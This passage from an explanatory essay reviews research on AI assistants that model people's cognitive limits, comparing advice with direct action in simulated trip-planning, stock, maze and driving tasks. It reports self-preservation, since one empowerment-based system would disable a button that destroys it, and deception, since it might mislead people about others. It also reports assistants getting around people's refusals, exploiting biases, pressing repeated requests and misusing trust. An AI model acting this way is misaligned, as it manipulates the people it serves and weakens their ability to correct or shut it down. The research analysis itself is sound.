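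In their first test, a simulated person planned a day trip from a choice of 100 sights, with 12 hours available and a limited tolerance for admission fees. About half of the 75 simulated people also had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared the assistant with three systems that acted on the person's behalf. One watched the person plan for a while, inferred their goals and biases, and took over. Another first asked the person to compare pairs of trips. The third acted by default but could hand a decision back to the person when it was unsure.

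From the 18th interaction onwards, people with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than people with any of the other systems. The advantage comes late because the assistant needs the person's agreement for every change, while the other systems can build a whole trip at once.

The second test was managing stocks of three products over 50 periods. Each simulated person planned with a single estimate of future demand, which was too high for some and too low for others. The scores below are averages over 20 runs.

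| Who made the decisions | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| System that acts but can hand decisions back | 163.1 |
| System that watches the person, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Person with an assistant that can advise or act | 175.0 |
| Person with an advising assistant | 185.5 |
| System that knows the person's true goals | 187.6 |

The advising assistant nearly matched a system that had been told the goals, but it needed the person's attention in all 50 periods. Someone willing to make only a few decisions did better by letting a system act on its initial guesses.

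Inferring the person's biases helped in both tests, but only slightly in the second. In the stock test, the advising assistant scored 3% to 7% more than versions that assumed everyone was unbiased, too optimistic or too pessimistic. In the day trip test, it identified whether someone had the anchoring bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions. After 11 interactions, it outperformed versions that assumed everybody had the bias or nobody did.

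In the day trip task, the assistant that could also act directly was ahead from the eighth interaction on. Part of its advantage came from adding distant sights that simulated people with the anchoring bias would have refused to consider. When none of them had this bias, being able to act did not significantly help compared with advice alone. So the assistant gained most from acting where it got around people's refusals. De Peuter and Kaski note that the person can't interrupt it if it acts badly.

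De Peuter and Kaski think advice did well mainly because people ignore bad suggestions, whereas a bad change that the assistant makes directly stays in the plan. Being able to refuse advice protects people when the assistant is wrong about their goals, but it may not when the assistant is wrong about how they think. The experiments didn't test that second kind of error, because the simulated people followed the same response model that the assistant assumed. The only mismatch was in the amount of noise. In the day-trip experiment, the assistant assumed β = 2 for everyone when the true values ranged from 1 to 4, and this made no difference. De Peuter and Kaski accept that anyone is unlikely to have a perfect model of a real person. They also warn that some biases could lead people to follow bad advice, in which case the option to refuse wouldn't protect them.

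### Suggestions that are hard to check

Refusal has another weakness, which is that people may turn down good advice because they can't tell that it is good. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of their code that would improve it, because reading it would take all day, and accept a small patch that does less. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, built this into the response model. The same researchers carried out the study of forgetful users in the T-shaped maze. The person accepts a proposal with probability

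P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × g(d)))).

The gain is how much the person would prefer the proposed result to what they have now, and κ is how decisively they respond, much like β. The distance d is how far the proposal is from the current situation, and g(d) increases with d. The parameter ρ measures how much the burden of checking a distant proposal puts this person off.

This formula lets us drop the assumption that weighing the prizes at the fork carries no burden. Let κ = 1 and g(d) = d², as in the paper's main experiment, so a prize four steps away has g(d) = 16. A far prize worth 10 is a gain of 7 over the near one. With ρ = 0.3, the burden is 4.8 and the person accepts 90% of the time. With ρ = 0.5, the burden is 8 and they accept only 27% of the time, although they would love the prize. If everyone who refuses takes the near prize, the average at even odds is 6.1 for ρ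 = 0.3 and 3.9 for ρ = 0.5. Advice does worse than taking the person right once ρ is above about 0.38.

The assistant would therefore like to know ρ, and the best way to find out is often to make a proposal that the person will probably refuse. Zhu and colleagues measure how much one response reveals about ρ by its Fisher information, which for this formula is

κ² × g(d)² × P(accept) × (1 − P(accept)).

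They illustrate it with κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and a gain equal to the distance. The table lists a few of the resulting values.

| Distance of the proposal | Probability that the person accepts | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

Anyone can easily check a nearby proposal, so the response hardly depends on ρ. Nearly everyone refuses a very distant one. The most informative proposal lies in between, and Zhu and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the person is more likely to refuse it than accept it.

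The planner looks two proposals ahead and works out how each possible response to the first would change its beliefs before it makes the second. The tests used simulated people in a small network of paths, where a shared corridor led to four branches. The assistant had five proposals to get the person to the end of the branch they preferred, without being told which one it was. When checking was hard (ρ = 0.30), the planner succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that also learned about the person, but chose whichever proposal looked best immediately, succeeded in 21.5%. One that always proposed the most valuable place never succeeded. An assistant that already knew the person's goal and limits succeeded 99% of the time, so not knowing them still greatly reduced the planner's success rate.

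A second task had two turns, and the assistant could use the first to test which of two goals the person preferred. The planner always ran this test and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs, against 55.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn. The two planners differed less in value, 4.73 against 4.54, because the goals were worth 5 and 4.

When checking was easier, at ρ = 0.18, the planner had no advantage over the simpler methods. The simulated people also followed the formula exactly. Zhu and colleagues chose distance as the measure of difficulty, but they say the right measure probably depends on the task. In code, for instance, the number of other parts of a program that depend on a change may matter more.

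### Doing the looking ahead for people

One way to reduce the burden of checking is to turn distant consequences into something a person can see immediately. The aids in *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) use this idea. *Digital Companions for Goal-Setting, Goal-Achievement, and Self-Improvement*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how a computer works out how much each action contributes in the long run and rewards the person for it straight away. One application is a to-do list that works like a game. The method mathematically guarantees that the rewards won't accidentally encourage counterproductive behaviour.

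Four increasingly realistic experiments by Lieder and colleagues suggest that the approach can help people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less, finish their work on time and spend less time on unimportant tasks. Unlike the simulations above, these experiments are evidence that a machine can do part of people's planning while leaving the decisions to them.

This leaves open where the long-term values come from. With a to-do list, people can state their goals, and the aid only has to work out what follows from them. At the fork, the assistant doesn't know whether the far prize is worth 10 or 1, so the best it can do is label the right turn with the average, 5.5, and the left turn with 3. Someone who trusts the labels and sees nothing else goes right 92% of the time, whatever the prize is worth to them. They average 5.3, which is much better than 3.1 but worse than the 6.4 they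 would get by hearing about the prize itself. A label is easier to take in than a description, but it replaces the person's judgement of the prize with the assistant's guess.

### When refusing has a cost

In the examples so far, the person's own choice stands by default, but many real systems act unless someone stops them. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) studied teams like this in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*. The machine announces an action, and the person either allows it or overrides it, which takes some effort. The machine infers both the person's limits and how much effort overriding takes. It is Bayes-adaptive, meaning that its planning takes into account how its beliefs will change as the person responds.

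In their main example, someone wants to eat healthily and asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. From a distance the person prefers the restaurant, but next to the shop they would take the wheel, stop for a doughnut and regret it later. A car that understands this can propose a detour that is two steps longer and avoids the shop. The person doesn't think saving two steps is worth the effort of taking control, so they accept the detour.

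The simulated car learned to do this after the person had overruled its first attempts at the short route. The outcome depended on the penalty for overruling the car. At 0.2 or lower, the person intervened whenever they disagreed and ended up with the doughnut. Between 0.21 and 0.4, the detour worked. Above 0.4, the car could take any route without being overruled, including the one past the shop.

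The detour is easy to defend because this person had asked for help with eating healthily, but the fork is a harder case. In the model, people overrule the machine only if its action looks worse than their own choice by more than the cost of overruling. If the machine announces that it is going right, the short-sighted person thinks they are losing 3, while a far-sighted person who values the prize at 1 knows that they are losing 2. Any cost high enough to stop the short-sighted person from objecting also stops the far-sighted person, who is right to object. The person formally keeps every option, but the machine can infer less from their silence as the cost rises.

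In a second simulation, the person believed that diagonal moves never worked, when in fact they failed 10% of the time. The machine inferred this belief within about ten steps and did consistently better than the person would have alone. When Çelikok and colleagues instead gave the machine the wrong beliefs and the person the right ones, the machine learned from being overruled and ended up performing about as well as the person.

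Persuading someone can also take more time than it saves. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. The machine's model correctly treats the rover's long-range sensor as reliable, while the person thinks it is nearly useless. The machine could repeat each measurement until the person was convinced, but that may take longer than driving to every rock, as the person originally wanted to do.

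### Keeping options open without inferring goals

An assistant might avoid inferring goals altogether and try to keep as many of them as possible within the person's reach. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, worked out such an objective. They consider a wide range of goals a person could have. For each one they calculate C, the probability that the person would achieve it if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

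power = log<sub>2</sub>(sum of C<sup>ζ</sup> over all the goals).

ζ must be above 1 so that being able to achieve a few goals reliably counts for more than a small chance at many. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes has a power of 3 bits.

We can apply this to the first fork by considering two goals, reaching the near prize and reaching the far one, and ignoring the discount. Suppose the person values the prize they want at 3 and the other at nothing. If they want the near prize, they get it 95% of the time. They can't see the far prize, so if they want that one, they choose the correct direction half the time. Their power is log<sub>2</sub>(0.95² + 0.5²), or about 0.2 bits. Pointing out the far prize raises their chance of reaching it to 95% and their power to about 0.9 bits. Taking them to the right makes one goal certain and the other impossible,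 which gives 0 bits. The objective favours advice over action without any estimate of what the person wants.

But the assistant needs a model of human limits to do this. If it assumed that the person could see the whole path, it would calculate that they already had 0.9 bits and say nothing. Heitzig and Potham require a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have, including their mistakes. They leave out only the attempt to find out which goal a person actually has.

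A person's cognitive limits also determine how many options the assistant should offer. Heitzig and Potham find that the best number for a noisy-rational person with rationality β is roughly (exp(β) − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is about 2 options at β = 1 and about 19 at β = 3. The assistant also sometimes asks people to confirm an instruction in case they gave it by mistake. In one example with a 10% error rate, it asks once.

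This proposal is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that it produces useful assistants. Giving all goals equal weight makes no difference when every option can stay open, but it gives poor guidance when keeping one option open closes off another that the person cares about far more. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gradually gives more weight to the goals that people seem to have.

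They also found some less welcome behaviour. In most cases, the system would let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief made it easier for everyone to reach their goals. They suggest a penalty to discourage this and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

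### Letting longer deliberation define the goal

A different proposal keeps the idea of a goal but defines it as what the person would conclude after thinking for much longer, with help. Critch and Krueger call this help AI-assisted deliberation, meaning helping people reflect and reach decisions they endorse on reflection. This help could include arguments too complex for people to find themselves.

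One way to supply the missing computation might be HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a scheme Christiano proposed in which someone answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. At the fork, the short-sighted person, who sees only two steps ahead, could ask a copy standing two steps along the path to the right. The copy sees the prize two steps further on, four steps from the fork, and reports whether they want it.

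In this scheme, the system needs only to predict how the person would answer small questions, where they are fairly reliable, and combine the answers, so no one has to identify the person's mistakes. The system would be mimicking a person with far more time and help than anyone has, which suggests a way past Christiano's own objection that accurate prediction leads only to mimicry. But it would have to predict a great many answers. If every step offers two directions and each person can see two steps ahead, looking 20 steps ahead takes about 350,000 people.

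The scheme depends on people being able to divide hard questions into easy ones and combine the answers without errors building up. If every copy shares a misconception, consulting more copies won't remove it. The research group Ought has run some early tests of the method. Critch and Krueger also mention evidence that automated programs delivering a form of talking therapy reduced some symptoms of distress. Such programs might therefore help people with stressful decisions, but this evidence doesn't show that they could define anyone's goals.

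Thinking longer may also not lead to a single conclusion. In Slovic and Tversky's study, hearing an argument for one side changed some people's minds. If the order of the arguments matters, whoever sets the order influences the goal. Even SuperReasoner, Joe's imaginary counterpart with unlimited intelligence, might never rank cake above fruit.

### What people can't recognise as good

An assistant that only advises can't take people beyond what they can recognise as good. Suppose the person at the fork hears about the far prize but thinks it is worth 2 when it would turn out to be worth 10. They go right 27% of the time and average 4.9. A system that took them there anyway would get them 10, which is the autonomy advantage from the last section, but only if it were right that they had misjudged the prize.

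Misjudgements like this are likely in the cases that worried Christiano, such as designing a city. Once a system's plans are much better than anything an expert could produce, the expert may be unable to tell them from plans that only look good. Advice could still help people by catching what they overlooked, and a good explanation might let them recognise better plans than they could on their own. People can get the remaining gains only if they trust the system to act on plans they haven't checked.

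There can be good reasons to leave the choice to someone who will probably get it wrong. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who is confident that a patient should have an anaesthetic to help them sleep but expects the patient to refuse. The law requires the doctor to ask anyway. Critch and Krueger distinguish two rules for an AI system, which could defer when the person is more likely to be correct or when the person will believe that it should have deferred. The two rules differ when someone is mistaken but still wants the final say, perhaps because they want people in general to stay in control. Under the second rule, an expected loss in a single case is no reason to override the person.

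But handing over a choice doesn't always put the person in control. Critch and Krueger point out that a situation confusing enough for a system to hand over to people may be too complex for them to reason about, or may trigger their biases. Even a self-driving car has to allow for the driver's reaction time when it hands over control. An assistant that leaves a choice to people still needs some idea of what they can handle.

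### When advice becomes pressure

An assistant that is confident of its advice has a reason to seek ways to get people to accept it, and the simplest is to ask again. Suppose the far prize is worth 1 and the person knows it. Each time the assistant suggests going right, they agree by mistake with probability 0.119. If it keeps asking until they agree, they go right 47% of the time with up to five attempts and 72% with up to ten. With up to five attempts they average 2.1, compared with 2.9 if the assistant had said nothing.

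Asking for confirmation has the opposite effect. If the person has to choose the right turn twice before it counts, someone who values the prize at 1 goes right on only 1.4% of visits, and someone who values it at 10 goes right on 99.8%. If the two values are equally likely, the average payoff rises from 6.38 to 6.48, close to the maximum of 6.5. Both calculations assume that each answer is independent of the others. Real people are more consistent, so they would probably resist repeated requests better than calculated here, but they would also be more likely to confirm their mistakes.

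A model of human limits gives an assistant stronger ways to influence a person. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person could exploit their biases to weaken their control. The doughnut detour uses the same knowledge that a car working for the doughnut shop would need. Critch and Krueger compare the risk to that of a busy executive who relies on advisers, who may manipulate the executive, intentionally or not. They add that a system could win people's trust by satisfying their short-term preferences, then use that trust in ways those people would regret.

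Forbidding an assistant to lie isn't enough, because it also influences people by choosing what to mention. When someone has a settled preference and has merely overlooked an option, as at the fork, mentioning the option helps them get what they already want. Joe in the cafeteria has no settled preference. If an assistant describes the cake and the fruit accurately and lets him choose, he may well pick whichever it mentions first.
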